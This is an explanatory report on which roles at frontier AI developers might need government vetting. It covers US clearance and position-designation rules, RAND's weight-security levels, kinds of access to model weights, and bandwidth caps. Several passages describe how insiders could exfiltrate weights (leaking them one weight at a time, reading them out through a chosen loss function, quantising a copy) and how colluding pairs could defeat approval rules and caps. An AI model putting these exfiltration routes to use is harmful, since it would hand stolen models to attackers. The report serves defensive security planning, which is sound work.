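# Which roles at a frontier AI developer would need government vetting

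## What is government vetting, and what would it protect at an AI developer?

Government vetting is a state's check of a person's background and conduct, both before they take a sensitive job and while they hold it. In the United States, it covers federal employees, members of the armed forces and government contractors. An engineer who builds commercial products at a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, belongs to none of these groups, so the company decides whom to hire and trust.

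That arrangement has come under pressure because foreign governments want what these companies have. On 8 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for eavesdropping and code-breaking, said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Six months earlier President Trump had told several agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships could include help with vetting staff, but he did not specify which staff. Deciding whom to vet requires asking what a given employee could take or damage, and whether a background check would reveal anything useful about the risk.

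### Model weights and algorithmic secrets

A trained AI model consists of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, which engineers call its weights. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines an AI model as the "parameter values or weights" that fix a mathematical function from input data to output predictions. Calculating the weights takes an enormous amount of computing, but copying them takes very little. A thief who copies them has the model and, with suitable hardware, can run it where the developer can't monitor it and strip out its safeguards.

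The second, less tangible asset is algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished techniques or know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. A secret might be a change to the training procedure or the knowledge that a promising approach fails at large scale. A stolen secret helps a rival train its own models for as long as it stays useful, whereas stolen weights give the rival only one model, which newer models will overtake. Someone may also be able to explain a secret in a short conversation.

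An insider is anyone with authorised access who could misuse it, knowingly or not. The most obvious harm is theft, in which an employee copies the weights out of the company's network. Sabotage means changing the weights or corrupting the data and code that produce them. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers both, since its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, their modification and their removal. Algorithmic secrets are typically lost through disclosure, which can happen without malice, as when a researcher says too much to a friend at another company. Some people can also do damage with powers they legitimately hold. A system administrator can grant an accomplice access or delete the logs that would expose a theft, and an executive can order staff to skip a safeguard.

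Vetting can help prevent these harms only when insiders play a part in them. In September 2026 the NSA (2026), with the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that China-based companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and anyone who can query the second model can attempt it. Vetting employees would not stop that. Nor would it stop a hacker who breaks in through a software flaw, although an insider can make the break-in much easier.

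How much protection a developer needs depends on who it expects to attack it. RAND, an American policy research organisation, grades the protection of model weights on a scale of five security levels. A developer at SL1 can keep out amateurs. The middle levels cover attackers ranging from professional criminals to capable states running routine operations, and SL5 is meant to withstand the top operations of the strongest states. A matching scale, ISL1 to ISL5, grades the protection of algorithmic secrets, which RAND calls "algorithmic insights". Higher levels on these scales place stricter requirements on staff.

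### How US vetting works

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a reference sheet that Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at RAND wrote for the US government, divides the process into as many as six steps. It starts with a conditional job offer and, if the job requires a security clearance, a sponsor. A clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information. A federal agency has to sponsor the applicant, sometimes through a contractor that already does classified work, and the applicant has to need classified information for official duties.

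This first step is awkward for an AI developer because the weights of a commercial model are ordinarily private property, not classified information, so handling them doesn't give an engineer grounds for a clearance. Agencies can also sponsor people for positions they consider sensitive, but only positions in the government or in its service. To vet the developer's staff, either the company would have to take on government work that brings them into the system, or the government would have to find another way to check them.

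In the second step, the applicant fills in a detailed questionnaire. Applicants for riskier positions answer more questions, and false or missing answers can lead to a refusal. Many applicants also give fingerprints, which officials use to confirm identity and search criminal records. The agency then does an initial check of credit records, citizenship records and federal financial and law-enforcement databases. If it finds nothing alarming, it may issue an interim clearance so the person can start work, and it can withdraw that clearance at any time.

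Next, a background investigator verifies the applicant's answers, collects records and, for higher levels of trust, interviews the applicant, references and other contacts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out more than 95 percent of these investigations. An adjudicator at the hiring or sponsoring agency then decides the case by reading the file against written standards. For clearances, these are the National Security Adjudicative Guidelines (SEAD 4), which cover matters such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability. Some agencies add a polygraph test, or a medical or psychological examination.

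Adjudicators judge risk to a particular agency's mission, and Walsh and colleagues note that one agency may accept an issue that another would not. A favourable decision therefore means that officials looked at what they could find and thought the remaining risk tolerable for a particular kind of work, not that they certified the person's loyalty. Nobody has yet settled how to define that work for someone who trains commercial language models, or which agency's risk tolerance should apply.

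The last step, continuous vetting, has no end date. Until recently the government reinvestigated cleared people every five to ten years, which left long gaps in which someone could run up debts or meet a foreign recruiter. It now enrols all vetted staff in an automated system that regularly checks their names against databases covering terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit and public records. Individual agencies can add their own checks. Staff still complete a new questionnaire every five years, and they must report certain changes in their own lives and worrying behaviour in themselves or colleagues.

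### Clearances, public trust and need to know

Security clearances have three levels, based on how much a leak could harm national security. A leak of Confidential information could cause damage, a leak of Secret information serious damage, and a leak of Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". Some Top Secret material is kept in separate compartments, and each requires specific approval to access.

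None of these levels is enough by itself to give someone access to a file. The holder must also have a need to know, meaning that their job requires that particular information. An AI developer can adopt this rule without help from the state. If a company lets only twenty people access the weights of its newest model, it reduces its exposure even before anyone checks their backgrounds, and fewer people need vetting.

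Public-trust positions are a separate category. They involve no classified information, but poor judgement or misconduct in them could harm the government's operations or the public's confidence in them. The agency checks a candidate's character and conduct as part of deciding whether to hire them. In principle, this is the better analogy for many jobs at an AI developer, because an administrator who can rewrite access permissions could do harm without ever reading a secret document. But the category exists for government work, and a private company cannot place its own staff in it.

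A company can run an ordinary employment background check. It typically hires a vendor to confirm a candidate's identity, education and past jobs and to search court records, then decides for itself whether to hire the candidate. Most employers do this once, at hiring. When a candidate passes, the company learns that the CV is accurate and that the vendor found no serious record, but it learns little about whether a foreign intelligence service is interested in the person.

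### What an employer can check

A company can check some of the same sources as the government, such as public records and, with the candidate's permission, credit reports. But a private employer cannot search federal law-enforcement files, banks' reports of suspicious transactions, official records of a person's foreign travel, or intelligence agencies' records. For example, a researcher might become friendly with a consultant he met at a conference abroad. If the company hears of the friendship at all, it sees a professional contact, while an intelligence agency may know that the consultant works for a foreign intelligence service.

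Employers can do some screening themselves, and export-control law offers a model. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country. Companies in defence, aerospace and semiconductors have worked under this rule for decades, and they comply through technology control plans, which set out in writing who may see what. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that AI developers adapt these plans. The arms-export regulations also describe a form of screening that an employer can carry out. Nationality alone does not bar a person from defence articles, and the regulations permit certain transfers if the company screens the employee for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there, business ties or continuing contact with a foreign government's agents. However,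 much of this information has to come from the employee, and an employee who means to steal has a strong reason to leave it out.

A company could hire specialists to look for an employee's foreign ties without relying on the employee's word. In California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, it would then have to comply with the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). According to Just Security, the act applies when an employer uses an "investigative consumer report" from a third party for employment purposes. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, obtain the person's written authorisation, and give them the right to request a copy of the report.

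These protections against false or unfair reports are sensible for most jobs, but they fit badly with counterintelligence, where investigators often need to learn something without alerting the person concerned. An applicant working for a foreign intelligence service could request the report and find out how much the investigators know, and perhaps how they know it. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the act's requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all. Lyons advocates more such checking, and his testimony is about what the law discourages. ICRAA allows a company to investigate its staff, but makes a confidential investigation by an outside firm very difficult.

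Government officials could get round the problem by running the check themselves, keeping the sensitive material and sending the company only a recommendation about access. Just Security favours this arrangement, but also suggests that Congress could override the disclosure rules for a defined set of sensitive AI roles. If officials recommended against access, the company could not weigh the evidence and the employee could not correct a mistake in it. People refused a clearance may be able to appeal, depending on the agency. A private employee who lost a post on an official's advice would need a similar right of appeal, which someone would have to create.

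### NSPM-11 and what has followed

Current US policy rests on the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. Most of the memorandum covers how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. One paragraph directs the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI technologies. These partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, better security for data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting".

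Those last four words are all the memorandum says on the subject. It names no roles and does not specify whether assistance means full clearances, a search of government databases or advice on how a company should run its own checks. It also places no duty on the companies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), describes the partnerships as voluntary. The firm asks whether taking part in another of the memorandum's plans, a reserve of private AI experts whom the government could call on, will become an informal expectation for companies that want defence business, and the same question could apply to vetting.

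A week after the memorandum, the government took a much blunter approach to the same worry. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it would need a licence before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could have access to two of its newest models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Just Security treats the episode as an argument for vetting. The argument has some merit, because vetting can at least distinguish between people of the same nationality, which an export control of that kind does not do.

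The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop the partnerships. The government and the developers came into closer contact over the same months. In August the NSA was taking a key part in a voluntary programme for testing new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). At the end of September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In a statement on 8 December, the NSA confirmed that it was working with the companies against foreign spies. In the passages that Lotz quoted, the agency described the companies' people as targets and did not say whom it would help to vet.

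The trade publication ExecutiveGov reported on a bill in Congress that would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a security playbook, with recommended protections for model weights and strategies to prevent foreign penetration of advanced systems. The playbook could easily include advice on which staff to vet.

The nearest thing to an official demand for clearances at AI companies concerns cryptography research. A Reuters report of 6 December, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed people who said the NSA was considering requiring clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. AI models have become good at finding weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet, and the agency also wants to see any significant findings first. The same people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already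 paused such research at the agency's request.

The asset at stake there is a discovery made with the model's help, rather than the weights or a training technique. The proposal would base the clearance on the subject of the work, whatever the researcher's job title. Clearances are common for private employees on sensitive government projects, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the government was right to decide who sees what in code-breaking research. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

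## By what test is a job judged to need vetting?

The US government grades a job before it investigates the person who will do it. In this step, called position designation, an agency estimates from the job's duties how much harm its holder could do, and the resulting grade sets the depth of the background investigation. The system doesn't apply to commercial AI developers, but it is the most detailed method the United States has for deciding whom to vet, and officials who help a developer with vetting will probably start from it.

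### How federal agencies grade a job

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, issues the Position Designation System jointly with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI and OPM's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* require agencies to use it for service members, civilian employees and contractors, and to keep a record of each result. The assessor works from a written description of the duties, so the job title matters little. OPM's *Suitability and Fitness Processing Manual* (2026) gives the example of a secretary, an office assistant and a program support assistant who can share one designation because they do the same work. Too high a designation wastes money on needless investigation, while one that is too low can put someone who hasn't been adequately vetted in a job where they could do harm.

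Every job gets two grades. The grade for sensitivity measures the damage its holder could do to national security. eCFR's *Designation of National Security Positions* (2015), part of the online edition of the federal regulations, defines a national security position as one whose occupant could cause "a material adverse effect on the national security". Jobs that require access to classified information qualify automatically, but a job can also qualify without any such access. There are three levels:

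- Noncritical-sensitive jobs could cause significant or serious damage.
- Critical-sensitive jobs could cause exceptionally grave damage.
- Special-sensitive jobs could cause "inestimable" damage.

The risk grade measures how much misconduct could harm "the efficiency or integrity of the service", which roughly means the government's ability to do its work competently and honestly. eCFR's *Designation of public trust positions and investigative requirements* sets the levels at low, moderate and high, and jobs at the upper two levels are public-trust positions. A critical-sensitive or special-sensitive job is automatically high risk, and a noncritical-sensitive job is at least moderate risk.

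The glossary to OPM's *Position Designation Tool* defines exceptionally grave damage as "extremely serious harm" and significant or serious damage as "noteworthy harm", which doesn't help an assessor much. The regulation's list of 21 kinds of critical-sensitive work is more useful. It includes approving war plans, granting security clearances, running key programmes whose compromise could do exceptionally grave damage, and controlling more than $50 million where misuse could do the same. The list doesn't mention AI, so an assessor grading a developer's staff would have to argue by analogy.

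For jobs below the critical-sensitive level, the system uses points. *Position Designation of National Security and Public Trust Positions* (2010), an older version, sets out the full arithmetic. The assessor goes through thirteen categories of duty, such as law enforcement, hazardous materials and computer systems. A duty scores 50 points if misconduct in it could have a severe impact, 15 if moderate and 1 if limited. Some duties are so dangerous that a single one makes the job high risk regardless of points. Managers must be graded at least as high as the people they supervise.

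The assessor then adjusts the total for the programme's reach and how closely the employee is supervised. A final score of 50 or more means high risk, 16 to 49 moderate, and 15 or less low. These adjustments can make the same duties high or low risk. For example, two duties of moderate impact score 30 points. If the programme has worldwide reach and the employee works with little supervision, each adjustment adds 15 points and the job is high risk at 60. If the programme affects only one agency and an expert closely reviews the work, each adjustment subtracts 10 points and the job is low risk at 10.

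The government updated the system in 2022, so some of these values may have changed. OPM's *Position Designation Overview* (2023), a set of training slides, still instructs assessors to add and subtract numbers and adjust for scope and supervision.

The final pair of grades determines the minimum investigation. Agencies are moving from five investigative tiers to three. The change is expected to take several years, according to *Personnel Vetting Basics*, a government fact sheet.

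| Grade of the job | Older tier | New tier | Standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive, low risk | 1 | Low | SF 85 |
| Non-sensitive, moderate risk | 2 | Moderate | SF 85P |
| Noncritical-sensitive, moderate risk | 3 | Moderate | SF 86 |
| Non-sensitive, high risk | 4 | High | SF 85P |
| Noncritical-sensitive, high risk | 5 | High | SF 86 |
| Critical-sensitive, high risk | 5 | High | SF 86 |
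| Special-sensitive, high risk | 5 | High | SF 86 |

In the older tier system, tier 3 is the investigation for a Secret clearance and tier 5 is the investigation for Top Secret. A person in a critical-sensitive job therefore undergoes a Top Secret investigation even if the job involves no classified material. This matters for AI developers because the US already bases the depth of an investigation on more than the secrecy of the files a person handles.

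### Selecting by information, place, material or function

Other American rules select people for vetting in private companies, and they differ in what they start from.

Under the rules for classified contracts, a contractor's employee needs a clearance if the work requires access to classified material. At an AI developer, this rule would cover only the staff on classified government projects. If the government treated model weights and algorithmic secrets as equally important, the rule would cover everyone with access to either, including a researcher who hears about a training technique in a meeting. The federal list of critical-sensitive work provides a precedent by including people with unlimited access to and control over unclassified information, even a company's proprietary information, if its disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage.

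At nuclear power plants, anyone who enters the protected areas without an escort must first pass a background check, whatever their job. At an AI developer, a test based on physical access would select technicians, guards and cleaners who can reach the machines that hold the weights. It would miss an engineer who logs in to the same machines from home, unless the company allowed access only from inside the building.

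Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens vet workers based on access to the material. Workers need federal approval, based on an FBI check, before they can have access to the listed germs and toxins. The same test at an AI developer would cover anyone who can get at a copy of the weights. The comparison is fairly close, because a thief can grow more of a pathogen from a tiny sample or copy weights and leave the original in place, and a stock-take doesn't reliably reveal either theft. But this test would leave out researchers who know the algorithmic secrets and have no access to the weights.

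The Defense Department selects nuclear weapons jobs for vetting by their function, screening and monitoring the people who guard, maintain or control the weapons. At an AI developer, this test would cover people who manage access permissions, keep the security logs or can switch off a model's safeguards. The US military applies a similar test to its computer systems. STIG Viewer's *Position Sensitivity* (2020), a copy of a military security requirement, treats jobs with privileged access to an information system as positions of trust, which need a sensitivity level and a matching investigation.

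The rules for power plants and pathogen laboratories are important precedents because they apply to private employees who may never see a classified document. The government can impose them because a company needs its permission to run a reactor or hold the pathogens. Congress has passed no such law for model weights. Who gets vetted would also depend greatly on whether jobs are selected by place, which brings in cleaners, by information, which brings in researchers, or by function, which brings in administrators. A developer facing a foreign intelligence service has reason to worry about all three groups, though not equally.

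### A graded proposal for AI developers

Just Security has proposed matching the check to the possible harm, a principle borrowed from the government. For most employees, the company would only confirm their citizenship or immigration status and compare their names with official lists of restricted people. Employees would undergo a deeper review of their foreign contacts if they query unreleased models or test models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest scrutiny. For the most sensitive roles, the company could adapt the government's clearance guidelines and add a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

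Export law is the reason to single out people who query a model, even though querying it doesn't let them take a copy of it. A developer's internal models are typically more capable and less restricted than its public ones, and they may produce technical information that the law forbids the company to release to certain foreign nationals. Testing a model on weapons is particularly likely to draw out such information. Just Security recommends that developers log what employees ask and what the model answers, because a record of opened files would miss information that the model generates.

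Vetting would not be enough for some foreign employees. Some controlled technology requires a separate export licence for each person, and the arms-export rules set a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security expects that developers may have to keep those employees out of work designed to elicit weapons-related answers, but does not think developers need to bar them from models in general.

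The proposal is meant to let foreign employees keep working under export rules, so it is a less complete guide to preventing theft and sabotage. A US citizen who can move the weights is as dangerous as a foreign colleague with the same access, so the top tier makes sense for both. The argument for reviewing the contacts of everyone who queries an unreleased model is weaker for citizens, because showing controlled technology to a citizen at home is not an export. The middle tier could also become very large. If a company's engineers use unreleased models for everyday coding, it would include most of the technical staff.

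Three tiers also leave some jobs without an obvious place. A researcher may know exactly how the company trained its best model but have no access to the weights. A chief executive may have no technical access but still be able to order others to use theirs. The SL5 Task Force, which Just Security cites for a similar graduated approach, uses five tiers. The rules for classified contracts deal separately with a company's senior officials.

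### Four questions to ask about a job

The federal rules and the Just Security proposal have enough in common to yield a test for jobs that neither of them names. It consists of four questions:

1. What could this person do alone?
2. How bad would it be?
3. Would anyone notice in time?
4. Would a technical control remove the need for vetting?

The federal list repeatedly refers to what a person can do alone. It covers people who can "independently compromise or exploit" pathogens or nuclear materials, and those who run critical infrastructure with "the ability to act independently without detection". At a developer, what a person can do alone should include any power they could give themselves. An administrator who has no access to the weights but can change the access list effectively has access. A two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action,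 lowers the danger because a spy would need to recruit or deceive a colleague.

The severity of the possible harm helps to separate the government's concerns from the company's. A stolen sales plan could hurt a developer badly, but that is an ordinary commercial loss, and an ordinary employment check is a reasonable precaution. Government vetting is easier to justify when a foreign state could gain something that harms the country. The need for protection also changes over time, since access to a frontier model may deserve a great deal of protection before release but little once free models have overtaken it.

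How quickly a company must notice harm depends on the kind of harm. It must catch a theft of model weights before the copy leaves its network, because a later alert may help prosecutors but won't recover the weights. It has more time to catch sabotage, because it can repair or discard a damaged model until it releases the model or relies on it for something important.

The last question follows from the federal scoring system, which subtracts points for close supervision. A developer can go further and redesign the job to remove the dangerous power, which is usually better than vetting where possible. A control that stops an engineer from copying the weights works equally well if the engineer has changed sides since being vetted or if a hacker has stolen their password. But whoever runs the control may have the power it removes from everyone else.

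An assessor should look for the worst thing a person could do with all their powers together. If it is not very harmful, or if others would stop it in time, the job does not need government vetting. The answers should not be added up like federal risk points, under which four duties of moderate impact score 60 before adjustment, above the line for high risk. A spy needs only one good way to steal the weights, and four minor powers don't normally provide one. The exception is a combination that defeats a safeguard, such as when the same person can both write and approve a change to the access rules.

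### The engineer who maintains the training cluster

A training cluster is a large group of linked computers on which a developer trains its models. The engineer who maintains it replaces faulty machines, updates software and restarts crashed training runs from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Suppose the company has given the engineer full administrative control of the machines, which is the most convenient arrangement when something breaks at night.

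Working alone, this engineer could copy a checkpoint, read the algorithmic secrets in the training code, or alter the code or data. The damage would depend on the model and the stage of training. A checkpoint has little value in the first days of training but is nearly the finished model by the last days.

Colleagues might not notice a theft, because the engineer moves very large files between machines as part of the job and an extra copy inside the network would look normal. Sending the copy out of the network is riskier for the engineer, as long as the company limits outgoing traffic and the engineer can't edit the logs. Sabotage could be harder to recognise, because large training runs often fail for innocent reasons and a deliberate fault can look like a hardware problem.

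Technical controls could remove much of this power. The company could encrypt the checkpoints and give the keys to another team. It could also build a tool that restarts a run without giving the engineer access to the machine, and require a second person's approval for direct access. Encrypting the stored files is not enough, because a machine normally needs readable weights to compute, and someone with full control of the machine may be able to read them from its memory.

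So the engineer with full control belongs in the group that needs the deepest vetting, while an engineer with the same title and salary who can only press a restart button probably doesn't.

The federal system would also treat the two engineers differently. If the government regarded the cluster as critical infrastructure, the engineer with full control would fit the critical-sensitive category almost word for word. But the regulation defines critical infrastructure by the effects of its "incapacity or destruction", which suits sabotage better than theft, because copying the model doesn't impair the cluster. The category for people who control proprietary information fits theft better.

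The 2010 scoring sheet gives a similar result. Major responsibility for running computer systems scores 50 points, and unlimited access to and control over proprietary information whose disclosure would do severe harm scores another 50. Adjustments for scope and supervision can subtract at most 30, so the job scores at least 70, which is high risk. If the company removes the engineer's access to the weights and code and has an expert review the engineer's work, the information duty no longer applies and the computer duty drops to 15 points. Worldwide scope adds 15 and close supervision subtracts 5, for a total of 25, which is moderate risk.

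The grade has to be revised whenever the engineer's access changes. When a federal job moves to a higher risk level, the employee may stay in the job, and the agency should start any deeper investigation within 14 days. That is too slow for a job with access to model weights, because an engineer could copy the weights on the first day. A developer should complete the check before it grants access.

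## Should everyone with access to model weights be vetted?

Before vetting everyone with access to model weights, a company or an agency has to decide which kinds of access it means. A company could list both an engineer with full control of a training cluster and an engineer who can only restart machines, because both work on machines that hold the weights. It could also list every employee who types questions into an unreleased model, because the weights produce the answers.

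### Five kinds of access

Permission to copy the weights is the most dangerous kind of access. Someone who can read the weights and write them to another machine can steal the model without help, as long as the network allows large outbound transfers. Few jobs need this permission, because a company makes full copies mainly when it opens a data centre or deploys a finished model.

Many more people run their own code on machines that hold the weights, and this can be almost as dangerous. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which introduced the five security levels, gives two examples. An engineer can copy the whole model by repeatedly running a seemingly harmless program that returns one weight at a time. They can also extract the weights through a program that returns only the model's loss, a measure of its error, if they can choose how the program calculates the loss.

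Researchers can fine-tune a model, or train it further for some purpose, without access to its weights. RAND describes a narrow interface through which trusted researchers send in data and corrections and get back only the results they need. Access is harder to restrict for interpretability research, which studies how a model works inside. RAND noted that popular software for interpretability and debugging gave its users the full weights. A safety researcher with these tools may be able to steal a model as easily as the engineer who trained it.

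Someone who only queries a model through an interface can misuse it or train another model on its output, but can't directly copy its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained an API key, a credential that lets software query a model. They had used Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, outside their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks, but nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

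The last kind of access is the power to approve other people's access. An approver who can't approve their own requests can't use this power to steal the weights alone, but with an accomplice they are as dangerous as the person they let in. An administrator who can change the permissions doesn't need an accomplice to steal the weights.

The list has to include people with access to the weights of models the company has already released as products. According to a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's public model Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which the company restricts to invited users because of its skill at cyberattacks. Fable 5 differs in its classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 without those classifiers.

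### RAND's requirements for staff

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and worked out a benchmark for each security level with their help. The benchmarks are starting points for security teams and have no legal force. They treat people as follows:

| Level | Who may reach the weights | Checks on staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees | Basic security training |
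| SL2 | Relevant employees, including the full development team | Regular training and drills |
| SL3 | At most 100 people with capped output, 50 on an isolated network and 20 who can make copies | Background checks for everyone; extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights or sensitive systems |
| SL4 | As at SL3, but no person or pair can physically reach the machines without further approval | Continuous reliability programme for people with direct access; occasional integrity tests |
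| SL5 | Nobody may work with the system alone | As at SL4, with bodyguards and counterintelligence support |

RAND does not count insiders among the threats that security level 2 (SL2) should stop, although it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. Protection against insiders starts at SL3, where a company keeps the weights in a few central places and researchers can no longer make their own copies. Anyone who works with the weights must use an interface that the security team has reviewed, a channel with capped output, or an isolated network in a room where no storage device can enter or leave.

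The SL3 limits of 100, 50 and 20 are the only headcounts RAND sets for access to weights. They allow 100 people in total if the smaller groups are part of the largest, and 170 if the groups don't overlap. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the group to "the low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that better interfaces would ease this conflict, because researchers could do more of their work without direct access.

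RAND doesn't define "extensive screening", and a company could do all of it at SL3 without the government. RAND first mentions government involvement at SL4, where it wants a programme comparable to the one the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons, including some monitoring of employees and "if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies". This fits the purpose of SL4, which is the first level meant to stop most ordinary operations by leading intelligence services.

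At SL5, any system that holds the weights needs as much protection as Top Secret compartmented information. For this, RAND cites a document on building and managing secure rooms, and tells companies to ask the government for the rest of the requirements. RAND doesn't specify whether staff would also need clearances.

### What developers have published

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the policies of twelve developers. Eleven of the policies cover weight security, mostly in general terms. Meta promises that only "a small number of experts" will have access to its most dangerous category of model. Microsoft reserves the weights of its most capable models for core research, safety and security teams, and NVIDIA initially limits frontier weights to "essential personnel". None of the passages on weight security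 that METR quotes gives the number of people allowed access or mentions background checks.

Developers have written more about technical controls. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described a system in which several people must approve a request for access to stored weights. The permission expires after a set time unless renewed, and the network allows outbound traffic only to approved destinations. OpenAI also said research sometimes required exceptions, which it would offset with other controls.

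Anthropic went further in May 2025, when it adopted a stricter security standard called ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorisation, tighter control over changes to systems, and limits on outbound bandwidth. The company's announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, reported more than 100 controls. One of them is binary allowlisting, under which a computer runs only programs the company has approved in advance. The bandwidth limits, which Anthropic called "preliminary", make theft slow or conspicuous because the weights are so large.

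The ASL-3 standard covers theft by "internal employees", but it has a large exemption. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as those who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Anthropic therefore did not promise strong protection against the people with the best opportunity to steal the weights. Two-party authorisation surely makes theft harder for them too, but the exemption is still a good reason to have a vetting programme, which would put these people first.

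The industry's progress since then is uncertain. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. The essay credits Anthropic with allowlisting, which RAND requires only at SL4, but notes that the company enforces its bandwidth limits in the network, whereas SL4 calls for limits in the hardware. According to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters.

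California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against transfer or modification by "internal or external parties". A company can comply by describing its technical controls, and the passage METR quotes doesn't require it to vet anyone.

### A large file and a capped link

Bandwidth limits are the main alternative to vetting. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), takes up 2,000 gigabytes (GB). Without a bandwidth limit, a thief could send the file out in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, which carries 1.25 GB a second.

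The thief doesn't need the whole file. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will round every weight to 4 bits, which shrinks this file to 500 GB and may leave the model working well. Many large models also consist of separate parts, called experts, and use only some of them for each word. RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might be dangerous, which would be 125 GB of the rounded copy.

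At SL3, RAND suggests that each approved researcher could take out 1 GB a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. At SL4 the cap covers every connection from the protected machines together, and RAND's example is 5 percent of the file's size a year, or 100 GB for this model. The theft would take this long:

| Outbound limit | Full file (2,000 GB) | 4-bit copy (500 GB) | Quarter of the 4-bit copy (125 GB) |
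|---|---|---|---|
| None (10-gigabit link) | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 100 seconds |
| One account, 1 GB a month | 167 years | 42 years | 10 years |
| Two accounts | 83 years | 21 years | 5 years |
| Fifty accounts | 40 months | 10 months | 11 weeks |
| SL4 cap, 100 GB a year in total | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

A lone researcher who stays within the quota makes no useful progress towards stealing the model weights, and a second researcher barely helps. Together they would need at least five years, and by then newer models will have overtaken the stolen one. The quota gives more protection than any background check against a researcher who has already decided to steal.

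The row for fifty accounts shows a weakness in RAND's example. Their combined quotas allow 50 GB a month, enough to remove the smallest useful copy in eleven weeks. Recruiting fifty researchers is implausible, but a hacker might take over their accounts, and an administrator might be able to raise one person's quota. A company should therefore cap total transfers across all accounts as well as transfers from each one.

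Strict caps are also hard to apply to machines that serve customers. A limit of 100 GB a year is about 3,200 bytes a second. A token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step, takes up about four bytes as plain text, so the link could carry some 800 tokens a second, enough for eight fast conversations at once. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some called them very useful and cheap, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Both camps seem to have a point, because a tight cap suits a research cluster but a popular product needs a much looser one.

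For products, RAND proposes special hardware that answers queries and cannot output the weights at all. In 2024 it knew of no working version.

### What two insiders could still do

A two-person rule stops a lone thief or a hacker who controls one account. It fails if two insiders work together, with one requesting access and the other approving it. A company can make this harder by drawing the approver at random from another team. If one of twenty approvers is an accomplice, each request has a one in twenty chance of going to the accomplice, and the requests that go to honest colleagues may arouse suspicion.

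The insiders would probably do better to avoid the bandwidth cap than to steal the weights slowly under it. The company sometimes has to move full copies of the weights to new data centres, and must exempt those transfers from the cap. Two engineers could try to add a destination to a genuine transfer. At SL3, RAND recommends that several people approve every full copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, so the pair would have to deceive or recruit someone else.

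They could also change the software that enforces the cap. RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code. If the person who writes the change counts as one of the two, a pair of insiders can satisfy the rule. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours, during which others can see the change and block it.

Two people with physical access could try to walk out with the storage drives, and no network limit would stop them. This is presumably why RAND specifies at SL4 that even two people together need further approval to reach the machines.

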